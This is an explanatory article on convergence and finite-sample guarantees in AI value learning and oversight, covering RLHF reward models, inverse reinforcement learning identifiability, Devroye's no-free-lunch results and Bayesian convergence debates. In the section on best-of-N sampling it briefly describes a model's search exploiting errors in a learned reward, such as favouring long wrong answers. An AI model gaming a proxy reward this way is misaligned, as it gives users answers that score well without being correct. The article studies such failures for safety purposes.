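# Infinite-data and convergence guarantees in AI value learning and oversight

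## What a guarantee in the limit says

Developers train modern AI systems partly on human judgement. People demonstrate tasks or compare a system's answers, and a learning procedure turns these demonstrations and comparisons into a training target. Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or ratings, so that a system can act on it. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. Researchers in both fields rely on theorems from statistics, reinforcement learning and game theory, many of which describe what a procedure does as data, computation or training time grow without bound. Theorems of this kind are called asymptotic guarantees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has put them near the centre of its alignment research.

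A developer has a limited number of labels from a particular group of people, and a training run that ends on a set date. How much a theorem implies for that run depends on what its proof assumes and on which quantity goes to infinity.

### The rating case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most familiar way to train a language model on people's preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain it with an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from 21 language models. When a user asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer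 a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

In reinforcement learning notation, the prompt is a state $x$ and the answer is an action $y$. A language model is a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good the action is. In longer tasks, each action affects the next state, and a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent of one another, so $\gamma$ drops out. It applies again when the model works as an agent over hundreds of steps.

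Raters disagree and make mistakes, so the fit needs a model of noisy choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let A be the long answer about Ramaphosa and B the short one about Zuma, and suppose A's true reward is 1 higher. (The number is invented; the PRISM record holds a single choice.) Then a rater picks A with probability 73.1%. A maximum-likelihood fit selects the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. For a single pair, if a share $\hat p$ of raters picked A, the estimated difference in reward is $\log(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the estimate is 0.99. If 65 do, which is unlucky but plausible, it is 0.62.

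The learned function $\hat r$ is a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what people want, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty from it during training. The penalty grows as the trained model's probability distribution moves further from a reference model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a weight $\tau$ sets its strength.

People can also supply demonstrations, either by writing good answers themselves or by carrying out a task while a system records each state and action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that any such method needs a behavioural model that links reward to behaviour. A common model assumes people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick action $a$ in state $s$ with probability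 proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the highest expected discounted reward attainable by taking $a$ in $s$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the better action. Bradley–Terry is the same rule with two options, one step and $\beta=1$.

A Bayesian learner handles either kind of evidence by keeping a probability for each hypothesis. The probability before the data is the prior. After seeing a choice, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose the reward difference between A and B is either 1 or 0, with a prior of one half on each. One vote for A raises the probability that the difference is 1 to $0.731/(0.731+0.5)=0.594$. Starting from the same prior, seven votes out of ten for A raise it to 0.69.

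### Convergence, rates and bounds

Here $\hat p_n$ is the share of $n$ raters who picked A, and $p$ is the true value, 0.731. A different group of raters could give a different $\hat p_n$, so a statement about its limit has to be about probabilities. The estimate converges in probability to $p$ if, for every margin $\varepsilon>0$, the chance that $|\hat p_n-p|\ge\varepsilon$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. An estimator that converges in probability to the true value is called consistent.

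For averages, Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 4* proves consistency in one line with Chebyshev's inequality. The chance that the average misses the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $s^2/(n\varepsilon^2)$, where $s^2$ is the variance of one observation, and this bound goes to zero as $n$ goes to infinity. At a fixed $n$, the same inequality is a finite-sample bound, which is a guarantee on the error that holds with a stated probability at a stated number of observations. A yes-or-no vote has variance of at most 1/4, so with 1,000 raters the chance that $\hat p_n$ misses by five percentage points or more is at most 10%, whatever $p$ is. With 100 raters the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

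Convergence with probability one, also called almost sure convergence, is stronger than convergence in probability. It requires the whole sequence of estimates to settle on the true value, except on a set of outcomes with total probability zero. The Carnegie Mellon notes show the difference with an example. A number $s$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and an interval sweeps across that range repeatedly, first in one piece, then in halves, then in thirds, and so on. The estimate $X_n$ equals $s+1$ when the $n$th interval covers $s$, and $s$ otherwise. The chance that $X_n$ is wrong shrinks towards zero, so $X_n$ converges in probability to $s$. But every sweep covers $s$ again, so the errors never stop and $X_n$ does not converge with probability one.

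If a developer refits a reward model each time labels arrive, convergence in probability allows bad refits to continue forever, as long as they become rarer. Convergence with probability one means that after some point every refit is good. *Mathematical Statistics* (University of Leicester, 1996) explains that convergence with probability one requires all later terms to be near the limit together, while convergence in probability considers each term separately. Neither definition specifies when the estimates become good.

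A rate of convergence describes how fast the error shrinks as $n$ grows. The typical error of an average falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times the data. Error bounds for reward models can shrink much more slowly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, proved that a neural reward model trained on comparisons converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error in predicted choices shrinks as $n^{-k/(k+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of features describing each answer and $k$ grows with the smoothness of the true reward. If $k=4$ and there are ten features, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many labels. With 768 features, the dimension Liu and colleagues give for the small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, it takes $2^{193}$ times as many, roughly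 $10^{58}$. That is a worst case over all reward functions of the given smoothness, and a real one may depend on only a few of the 768 directions. Still, with that many features, the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a small error at any number of labels a developer could buy.

There are also bounds for a fixed number of labels. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives one for Bradley–Terry fits with rewards between 0 and 1. With probability $1-\delta$, the sum of squared errors in the fitted reward differences over the $n$ compared pairs is at most $2e\log(N/\delta)$, where $N$ measures the size of the class of candidate reward functions. The constant looks too small, because the proof relies on $\sigma$ having a slope of at least $1/(2e)$ over the relevant range, and that slope should enter squared. This would make the constant $4e^2$, about 30, without changing the scaling.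 With the larger constant, a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.22 at 10,000 labels and 0.022 at a million. At 100 labels the bound is 2.2, which is uninformative because these errors cannot exceed 2. The bound also covers only the pairs that raters compared, and the language model will write answers that nobody compared.

### Four distances from the ideal

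A trained system can fall short of what its raters want for four separate reasons.

Identification fails when even unlimited data could not settle the question. Bradley–Terry choices depend only on reward differences, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. This is harmless because it changes no ranking either. In the PRISM record, the correct answer is also the longer one, which hints at a worse problem. If that held for every pair the raters saw, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length could predict the same choices, and a Bayesian learner who began with even odds between them would still have even odds after a billion labels. Pairs with a long wrong answer and a short right one would distinguish the two rewards. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 assumed the full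 probability distribution of the observations was known and asked what would remain in doubt. Only better data can resolve that doubt. More of the same data can even add to the problem. If raters skip the questions they find hard, ten times the labels come with ten times the skipped questions. A more capable system does not help either, and *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) sets this out as a formal proposition covering model complexity, search and AI capability. Demonstrations leave other ambiguities.

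A learner is misspecified when none of the hypotheses it considers is true. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that each answer has a single score shared by all raters. Suppose that raters fall into three equal camps, which rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Given equal numbers of each comparison, the fit converges to three equal scores, which predict an even split on every pair. More labels only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong prediction.

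Estimation error comes from too little data, as when 65 votes in 100 gave a reward difference of 0.62 instead of 1.

Optimisation error is the shortfall left when training has not reached the best point of its objective. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the learned difference is exactly 1, and $\tau=0.5$. The penalised objective is then highest, at 0.717, when the model answers A 88.1% of the time. If a run stops when the model answers A 70% of the time, the objective is 0.659. The shortfall of 0.058 is not caused by the raters or their labels.

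Learning theory has a standard inequality for three of these. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the risk, the average prediction loss over the whole population. The approximation error is the gap in risk between the best network in the chosen class and the best possible predictor. In the three-camp example, with loss measured as negative log-likelihood, it is 0.057 per comparison. The statistical error is the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between average loss on the sample and risk. The optimisation error is the gap in sample loss between the trained network and the network in the class that fits the sample best. The trained network's risk exceeds its sample loss by at most the statistical error. Its sample loss exceeds that of the lowest-risk network in the class by at most the optimisation error, and that network's sample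 loss exceeds its own risk by at most the statistical error. The excess risk, which is the gap in risk between the trained network and the best possible predictor, is therefore at most the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimisation error.

That sum cannot include a term for identification, because a reward for length and a reward for accuracy that predict the same choices have the same risk. The excess risk can therefore be zero even when the developer has the wrong reward. This matters more in value learning than in ordinary prediction, because the developer then uses the learned reward to steer a model that writes new answers.

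The theorem of Sun and colleagues shows that consistency covers little of a reward model's total error, since it proves only that the estimation error converges. It recovers the reward only up to a constant, which is harmless, and it assumes that the features capture everything the reward depends on. It rules out misspecification by assuming that every answer has a fixed true score and that differences in raters' biases follow a logistic distribution. It also requires the optimisation gap to be below a threshold that shrinks as labels accumulate, although the same paper calls it unrealistic to expect a network to reach the global minimum. Every step of the proof can be correct while a reward model fitted to real raters is far off because of identification, misspecification or optimisation.

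### What goes to infinity

Theorems about trained systems also differ in which quantity they let grow.

| Kind of theorem | What grows | In the rating case | Distance it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of a fit; posterior concentration | Labels | Raters compare more pairs | Estimation |
| Regret bounds; asymptotic optimality | Time steps | The model keeps learning while it serves users | Estimation, with mistakes made along the way |
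| Convergence of an optimiser | Training steps | Policy updates continue on a fixed reward | Optimisation |
| Equilibrium results; exhaustive search | Computation | The system searches longer for the best answer | Optimisation |

Posterior concentration occurs when a Bayesian learner's probability gathers around one hypothesis or set of hypotheses. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in hindsight. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its future value approaches the best value still attainable from its current situation. A game is in equilibrium when no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Results about equilibria usually don't specify how much computation the players need to reach one.

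In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet (2007) distinguished small-scale problems, limited by the number of examples, from large-scale ones, limited by computing time, and showed that the two involve different trade-offs. Much theory still leaves out limits on computation. For example, the classical analyses that Jiao and colleagues review set the optimisation error to zero.

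In RLHF, reducing one of these quantities can also increase another. In best-of-$N$ sampling, for example, the model drafts $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward. If $N$ grows while the labels stay fixed, the added computation brings the search closer to the maximum of $\hat r$, so the optimisation distance shrinks as promised. But Liu and colleagues warn that a larger $N$ also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. If $\hat r$ has learned to reward length, a search over ten thousand drafts returns one of the longest, whether or not it names the right president.

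## Why consistency settles nothing about one training run

Suppose the labels could identify the true reward, one of the candidate reward functions is correct, and the optimiser finds the best fit. Only estimation error remains, and the fitting procedure is provably consistent. If a developer then buys 100,000 labels and trains once, consistency alone puts no limit on the error in that run.

### Replacing the first N outputs

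Let $\hat\theta_n$ be a consistent estimate of a true value $\theta$ from $n$ labels. For any number $N$ and any value $c$, let $\tilde\theta_n$ equal $c$ when $n\le N$ and $\hat\theta_n$ when $n>N$. When $n>N$, both estimators have the same chance of missing $\theta$ by more than any given margin, and that chance goes to zero because $\hat\theta_n$ is consistent. A limit doesn't depend on finitely many early terms, so $\tilde\theta_n$ is consistent too. The same reasoning works for convergence with probability one.

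In the rating case, $\theta = 1$ is the reward of the answer naming Ramaphosa minus the reward of the answer naming Zuma. Let $N$ be ten billion and $c=-5$. The new estimator is still consistent, but with any number of labels a developer could plausibly buy, it predicts that 99.3% of raters will choose the Zuma answer.

An estimator that always returns $-5$ is inconsistent, but changing it to return $\hat\theta_n$ after ten billion labels makes it consistent. No experiment with fewer labels could tell the two versions apart, so good or bad results in practice can't show whether a procedure is consistent either.

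A convergence rate doesn't help unless its constant is known. Suppose a theorem shows that the typical error is at most $C/\sqrt n$ for some unspecified $C$. The doctored estimator, which is off by 6 for the first ten billion labels, satisfies this bound if $C$ is at least 600,000.

Nobody would use such an estimator, but because it is consistent, a developer who rejects it must be relying on some other belief about how estimators behave at ordinary sample sizes. The developer might hope that banning contrived estimators is enough to ensure that any sensible consistent procedure performs decently by 100,000 labels.

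### Devroye's results

That hope fails without assumptions about the data. A classification rule takes $n$ labelled examples and predicts the label of a new one. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate anyone could reach with full knowledge of the distribution. Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms*, defines a learning algorithm as consistent if its expected error, averaged over random training sets, converges to the Bayes error for every distribution as $n$ grows. Such algorithms exist, but Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that for any rule, consistent or not, and any fixed $n$, there are distributions with a Bayes error of zero on which the rule does almost no better than guessing.

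The standard proof uses coin flips. Take $K$ equally likely prompts, each with two candidate answers, and let a fair coin decide in advance which answer is better. Raters make no mistakes, so a perfect predictor exists. The rule sees labels for $n$ randomly drawn prompts. A new prompt is missing from that sample with probability $(1-1/K)^n$, and the labels the rule has seen carry no information about it, so on such a prompt the rule is wrong half the time. Averaged over all the ways the coins could land, the error is at least

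$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1K\right)^n.$$

For some choice of which answer is better on each prompt, the rule's error is at least as large as its average over all such choices. With 100,000 labels and ten million prompts, that means an error of at least 49.5%. With a hundred million labels and 145 million prompts, the error still exceeds 25%.

The bad distribution in this proof depends on $n$, though, and a developer faces only one distribution. Antos and Lugosi point out that bounds of this kind leave open whether the error falls quickly on each fixed distribution. Devroye also proved that for any rule and any sequence of positive numbers $a_n$ that goes to zero, however slowly, there is one distribution on which the error exceeds the Bayes error by more than $a_n$ at infinitely many sample sizes. In a stronger version, which Cesa-Bianchi presents as a no-free-lunch theorem, the error is at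 least $a_n$ at every sample size, provided that the sequence never increases and starts below a certain constant.

The lower bound on expected error can stay at 1/16 until $n$ reaches a trillion and then start to fall. So for every learning rule, including the consistent ones, there is a single world with perfectly predictable labels in which the expected error is at least 6.25% at every sample size up to a trillion.

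The proof again assigns better answers by coin flip, but now there are infinitely many prompts with slowly shrinking probabilities. After $n$ labels, a rule has seen at most $n$ different prompts. The probabilities are chosen so that the unseen prompts always have a total weight of at least $8a_n$, spread thinly over many of them. The rule gets about half of that weight wrong, or $4a_n$. By a standard tail bound, the chance that it gets less than $2a_n$ wrong is at most $e^{-2n}$. Summed over all $n$, these chances come to 0.157, so with probability at least 84% the error is at least $2a_n$ at every sample size. This 84% bound must hold for at least one fixed assignment of better answers, and under that assignment the expected error is at least $0.84\times 2a_n$, which is more than $a_n$.

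These worlds are contrived because nothing in them connects one prompt to the next. A real rater who prefers answers that name the right president will probably also prefer answers that name the right prime minister. Cesa-Bianchi notes that the theorem allows a consistent algorithm to converge quickly on some distributions. So, as Devroye concluded, any result about the rate of convergence must use assumptions about the distribution.

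The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that the probability that raters prefer an answer changes at no more than a bounded speed as the answer's features change. This guarantees a convergence rate, but only if the bound is known, because the slow-rate theorem holds even if the probability is infinitely differentiable. Labels can't confirm the bound, because a function with narrow bumps between the labelled points can match a flat one at those points. The reward-model bound of Sun and colleagues rests on an assumption of this type. A developer who trusts that result at 100,000 labels is relying on a belief about human preferences that may well be reasonable but doesn't follow from the consistency theorem.

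### A bound at a stated number of labels

The trick with the first $N$ outputs does not work against a finite-sample bound, because changing the output at 1,000 labels would make a claim about 1,000 labels false.

Suppose that 52% of raters prefer the better of two answers. A developer samples $n$ raters independently and adopts the answer that gets more votes. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed share $\hat p_n$ falls short of the true share $p$ by $t$ or more:

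$$P(p-\hat p_n\ge t)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

To derive the bound, let $Z_i$ be 1 if rater $i$ picks the better answer and 0 otherwise, and choose any $s>0$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold is at most its mean divided by the threshold. Applying this to $e^{s\sum(p-Z_i)}$ gives a bound of $e^{-snt}$ times $n$ factors of the form $E[e^{s(p-Z_i)}]$. Each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$, because $p-Z_i$ has mean zero and its two possible values are 1 apart. The bound is then $e^{ns^2/8-snt}$, which is smallest at $s=4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$.

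The vote goes wrong only if the share falls from 52% to 50% or lower, so $t=0.02$ and the chance of a mistake is at most $e^{-0.0008n}$. This bound drops below 5% at $n=3{,}745$ labels. Chebyshev's inequality requires 12,500 labels for the same guarantee.

Both inequalities are cautious. With 3,745 labels the vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and roughly 1,700 labels would give a 95% chance that it is right. The figure of 1,700 comes from the normal approximation, which rests on a limit theorem, so finite-sample bounds are not the only useful results. At 1,000 labels, the approximation gives an error probability of 10%, which is close to the exact value. Hoeffding's bound is much looser, at 45%, but it is guaranteed to hold.

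The guarantee assumes that the labels are independent and that most raters prefer the better answer. If each rater gave ten identical labels, 3,745 labels would carry the information of about 375, and the bound on the chance of a mistake would be 74%. If only 48% of raters preferred the better answer, perhaps because the worse one was longer, more labels would make the wrong verdict more likely.

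The 95% guarantee also covers only one pair of answers. A developer who runs 1,000 such votes could get up to 50 wrong verdicts on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 12,380 labels per pair, or about 12 million in total, are enough to get all 1,000 right with 95% probability.

The 95% is a probability over repeated samples. If many developers each gathered 3,745 fresh labels on the same pair of answers, we would expect at least 95% of them to pick the better one. Any one developer's verdict is either right or wrong, and the 95% describes the procedure that produced it.

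The figure is not the probability that this verdict is right. Suppose one vote ends 1,900 to 1,845 and another ends 1,875 to 1,870. The guarantee is the same for both, but the first vote is stronger evidence. To get a probability for this particular run, the developer needs a prior. Say that either 52% of raters prefer A or 52% prefer B, and that both are equally likely before the vote. Each vote in A's lead multiplies the odds in favor of A by $0.52/0.48$. A lead of 55 votes then gives a 98.8% probability that A is better, and a lead of 5 gives 60%. If the prior probability for A was only 10%, the lead of 55 gives 90%.

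A developer can still get a guarantee about a single trained model by testing it on new data. If the developer sets aside 3,745 comparisons that played no part in training, then with 95% probability the reward model's measured accuracy on them overstates its true accuracy by no more than two percentage points. This holds for any distribution and any training method. Devroye's theorem doesn't contradict it, because the theorem rules out guarantees made before training about what a rule will achieve, while the held-out test measures a model that already exists. The probability is again over the draw of test comparisons. The test covers only comparisons like those in the held-out set, and accuracy here means agreement with the raters' choices.

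### Convergence as a defence of induction

Philosophers had a version of this problem before statisticians applied it to learning algorithms. In the 1930s, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach wanted to justify inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones without assuming that nature is regular. His rule was to estimate the long-run frequency of a property as $m/n$ if $m$ of the first $n$ cases had it. If the frequency has a limit, this estimate eventually stays within any chosen margin of it, by the definition of a limit. If there is no limit, no other rule can find one. Someone who wants to know long-run frequencies therefore loses nothing by using the rule.

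Wesley Salmon, a former student of Reichenbach's, took up the problem that infinitely many rules share this property. Any rule of the form $m/n+c_n$ also converges, as long as $c_n$ goes to zero. Suppose $c_n=-1000/n$ and 52% of 3,745 raters have picked A. The rule then estimates A's long-run share at about 25%. Its estimate still converges to the true share as $n$ grows, so Reichenbach's argument supports it exactly as well as it supports $m/n$.

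Salmon tried to eliminate the rivals by other means. In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), he required estimates to satisfy normalising conditions, meaning that the estimates for a set of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes are never negative and sum to one. The rule above fails because it gives 25% to A and 21% to B. He also required linguistic invariance, meaning that an estimate must not depend on how people describe the outcomes. The rule $(m+1)/(n+k)$, where $k$ is the number of categories, violates this requirement. If seven of ten raters picked A and there are two categories, the estimate for A is 0.667. If someone splits A's votes into four strong preferences and three mild ones, the estimates for the two parts sum to 0.692.

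Salmon argued that the alternatives all lead to contradictions of this sort, but he had to restrict the predicates to which the surviving rule applies, and critics were unconvinced by the invariance requirement. Even if he was right, the extra conditions single out the rule, since convergence could not. The rule also gives poor estimates from small samples. After a single vote for A, it estimates A's long-run share at 100%.

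### A learner certain of its own success

Bayesian learners seem better placed, because theorems show that they converge to the truth with probability one. But the probability in those theorems is the learner's own prior. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argued that this makes the results an embarrassment, since they oblige a rational learner to be certain that it will succeed even at problems where failure is, in a precise sense, typical. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

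Belot's problems concern infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Suppose a supervisor audits an AI system's answers one by one, records a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure, and wants to know whether the failures will ever stop for good. The supervisor can't tell from any finite record, because it could be followed by passes forever or by occasional failures forever. Belot calls a prior open-minded about a question like this if, whatever the record so far, some continuation would bring the learner's probability for "yes" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

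One open-minded prior works as follows. With probability one half, every audit is a fair coin flip forever. Otherwise, the audits are coin flips until some changeover and passes from then on, and the changeover comes after $k$ audits with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$. An adversary who chooses the record can then keep the learner changing its mind:

- Ten passes in a row raise the odds that failures have stopped from 1:1 to 683:1.
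- A failure on the 11th audit drops them to 1:2,048.
- Twelve more passes bring them back to 4:3 in favour.
- A failure on the 24th audit takes them below one in 16 million, and 25 more passes restore 4:3.

If the pattern continues forever, failures never stop, yet the learner keeps returning to the view that they have probably stopped. Belot proved that every prior in this type of problem fails on some sequences. For open-minded priors, these sequences form a residual set, which is one standard topological sense of "almost all". Every prior nonetheless assigns probability zero to the sequences on which it fails. Belot acknowledges that non-Bayesian methods also fail on such problems, but he objects that Bayesians aren't allowed to admit that they might fail.

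He anticipated the reply that a rational supervisor should avoid open-minded priors. He argued that someone watching a physical system that is probably chaotic but might be periodic has no reason to think a finite record must settle which it is.

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), replied that no prior can be open-minded about every question and that closing one's mind is often reasonable. If the supervisor knows that each audit has the same unknown chance of passing, one pass and one failure are enough to conclude that failures will never stop. That conclusion is sound only if the chance is fixed, but developers keep updating their systems, which can change that chance. Huttegger also argued that topology and probability are different theories, so a topologically large set can have probability zero.

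Huttegger's main reply is that if the prior gives every finite record a positive probability, any finite record that begins a sequence on which the learner fails also begins one on which it succeeds. No observation could then reveal which kind of sequence the learner is facing. He therefore proposed a mathematical framework that treats two events as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. In this framework, the set of failures counts as empty, so convergence holds without exceptions.

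This is a good defence of the learner's rationality, but it helps a developer very little. As Huttegger says, which sets have probability zero depends on the prior, so the learner's assumptions still determine which failures count as having probability zero. He also agreed that people should not overstate the value of convergence theorems. He later argued in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) that standard probability theory cannot properly express the worry that some hypotheses stay out of reach however much evidence arrives. He proposed a nonstandard theory in which a learner can assign positive probability to its own failure on certain hypotheses.

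*Pride and Probability* proves that convergence is topologically typical for several natural classes of questions, and that every sufficiently complex class also contains questions for which it is atypical. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes a learner whose probability for a false hypothesis approaches one, which is worse than endlessly changing its mind. This learner can't distinguish its situation from having found the truth.

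### Failure in the limit as a warning

Someone who accepts all this can still defend consistency as a minimum requirement by arguing that a method that would go wrong even with unlimited data should not be trusted with less. This is a strong argument, and in some cases it can be proved.

Suppose that 52% of people prefer the better answer when they judge it carefully, but tired raters choose it only 48% of the time. The share observed in $n$ labels then has a mean of 0.48 at every $n$, and its mean squared error as an estimate of 0.52 is $(0.04)^2+0.2496/n$. The error that remains in the limit, $(0.04)^2$, is therefore a lower bound on the mean squared error at every finite $n$. A developer who works out on paper that the method converges to 0.48 instead of 0.52 knows this bound before buying any labels. The bound holds because the average estimate at each $n$ equals the limit, so more data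 only removes noise.

The floor can be low, however, and a consistent rival may be noisier. Consider an estimator that always moves the observed share halfway towards 50%. If the true share is 52%, it converges to 51% and never recovers, so it is inconsistent. But moving halfway also halves the noise:

| Labels | Typical error of the raw share | Typical error of the halfway estimate |
|---|---|---|
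| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,872 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |

The inconsistent estimator is the better choice below 1,872 labels. Cesa-Bianchi sketches the same crossing for learning algorithms in his notes and remarks that people may prefer the inconsistent one in practice. The advantage depends on the true share being near 50%. If it were 90%, the raw share would have the smaller typical error from the second label onwards. Choosing an estimator at 100 labels therefore requires some idea of the true share, and knowing which one is consistent doesn't help.

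Some methods also fail in the limit in ways that barely show up in finite samples. Cesa-Bianchi describes a greedy algorithm that classifies points on a plane by cutting it into regions, each time making the cut that reduces the error most. A small share $\varepsilon$ of the data lies in a striped square, where every cut reduces the error a little. The rest lies in a square divided like a two-by-two chessboard, where any single straight cut leaves both sides evenly mixed. To simulate unlimited data, the notes give the algorithm the true error of each cut. It keeps cutting the striped square forever, so its error never falls below $(1-\varepsilon)/2$.

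With a real sample, the algorithm would probably cut through the chessboard, because chance imbalances make some cut there look useful. Once it has made that cut, the next one really does help. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and there are 10,000 examples, the best cut in the stripes gains about 25 examples, while chance imbalances usually make the best cut through the chessboard appear to gain several dozen. The infinite-data analysis is right that looking only one cut ahead is a weakness of the algorithm, but it would poorly predict what happens with 10,000 examples.

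*The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument*, a blog post on statistics, suggests treating a limit as a model of finite samples that keeps only the important features. That fits the evidence better than treating the limit as a requirement. The normal approximation was an excellent model of the majority vote, but the greedy algorithm with unlimited data was a bad model of the same algorithm with a sample. A developer can find out whether a limit is a good model by simulating the procedure at the planned number of labels, under several plausible assumptions about the raters.

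Requiring convergence would also rule out too much. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot examines problems on which no method can guarantee convergence to the truth, and argues that they pose a difficulty for anyone who follows Reichenbach in treating that guarantee as the mark of a good method. Whether an AI system's failures have stopped for good is one such problem. A supervisor who accepted only methods with guaranteed convergence would have no method for answering it, even though some methods would predict the next thousand audits much better than others.

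## Rewards that unlimited demonstrations cannot identify

Inferring a reward from behaviour is another problem on which no method can guarantee convergence to the truth, because people who want different things can behave in exactly the same way.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes how estimation error can disappear as an observer watches someone indefinitely. For each state, the observer records the share of visits on which the person took each action. If the person keeps returning to every state, these shares converge with probability one to the person's policy. Similar counts converge to the transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state after each action. In the limit, the observer knows the policy and the environment exactly, and only has to infer the reward.

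Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given policy if the person acts optimally. Let the reward be a list $R$ with one number for each state. The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the person's policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ holds them for someone who takes action $a$ everywhere. The value $V$ of following the policy satisfies $V=R+\gamma P_\pi V$, so $V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. Taking action $a$ once and then going back to the policy is worth $R+\gamma P_aV$. The policy is optimal exactly when no such detour pays, which means that for every action $a$,

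$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0.$$

These inequalities are linear, so the sum of two solutions is also a solution, and so is any positive multiple of one. A constant reward always satisfies them, because if every state has reward $c$, then $V$ is $c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere and no detour changes the return.

An observer who assumes only that a person behaves optimally can't rule out a constant reward, even by watching them in new environments. As Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, someone who is indifferent between all outcomes could follow any routine. Stronger assumptions about the person can rule out the constant reward. If the person also takes every optimal action some of the time, a constant reward implies that every available action will eventually appear, so one steady habit refutes it. If the person is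 Boltzmann-rational, a constant reward implies that they choose uniformly at random. Many other wrong rewards remain possible even under these stronger assumptions.

### Changes that leave behaviour alone

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data as a set of changes to the reward that do not affect the data. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the state, the action and the next state.

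Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

$$R_2=c\,R_1,\quad c>0.$$

Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and sets

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose that $\gamma=0.5$ and that $\Phi$ is 10 for a hallway and 0 everywhere else. The reward for entering the hallway then rises by 5. The reward for leaving it falls by 10, but one step later, so discounting reduces this change to 5 and the two changes cancel. Along any path that starts in $s$, the discounted added terms sum to $-\Phi(s)$, because each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels with the $-\Phi(s')$ of the following step. The value of every action in $s$ therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$, and the differences between these values don't change.

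Redistribution over next states moves reward from one possible result of an action to another, while keeping the action's expected reward the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')]=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[R_1(s,a,s')].$$

An optimal demonstrator's behaviour is the same after all three changes, and after many others. If someone always picks tea over coffee, tea could be better by 0.01 or by 1,000. Formally, $R_2$ fits the behaviour of a person with reward $R_1$ if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

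$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. Skalse and colleagues proved that a demonstrator who takes every optimal action some of the time leaves all such rewards open and rules out all others.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who makes mistakes at a predictable rate, reveals more about the rewards than a perfect one, because the size of the gap between two actions affects how often the person picks the worse one. With $\beta=1$, doubling all the rewards raises the chance of picking an action that was better by 1 from 73.1% to 88.1%, so the demonstrations depend on the scale of the rewards. But the observer has to know $\beta$ to recover that scale, since doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ gives 73.1% again.

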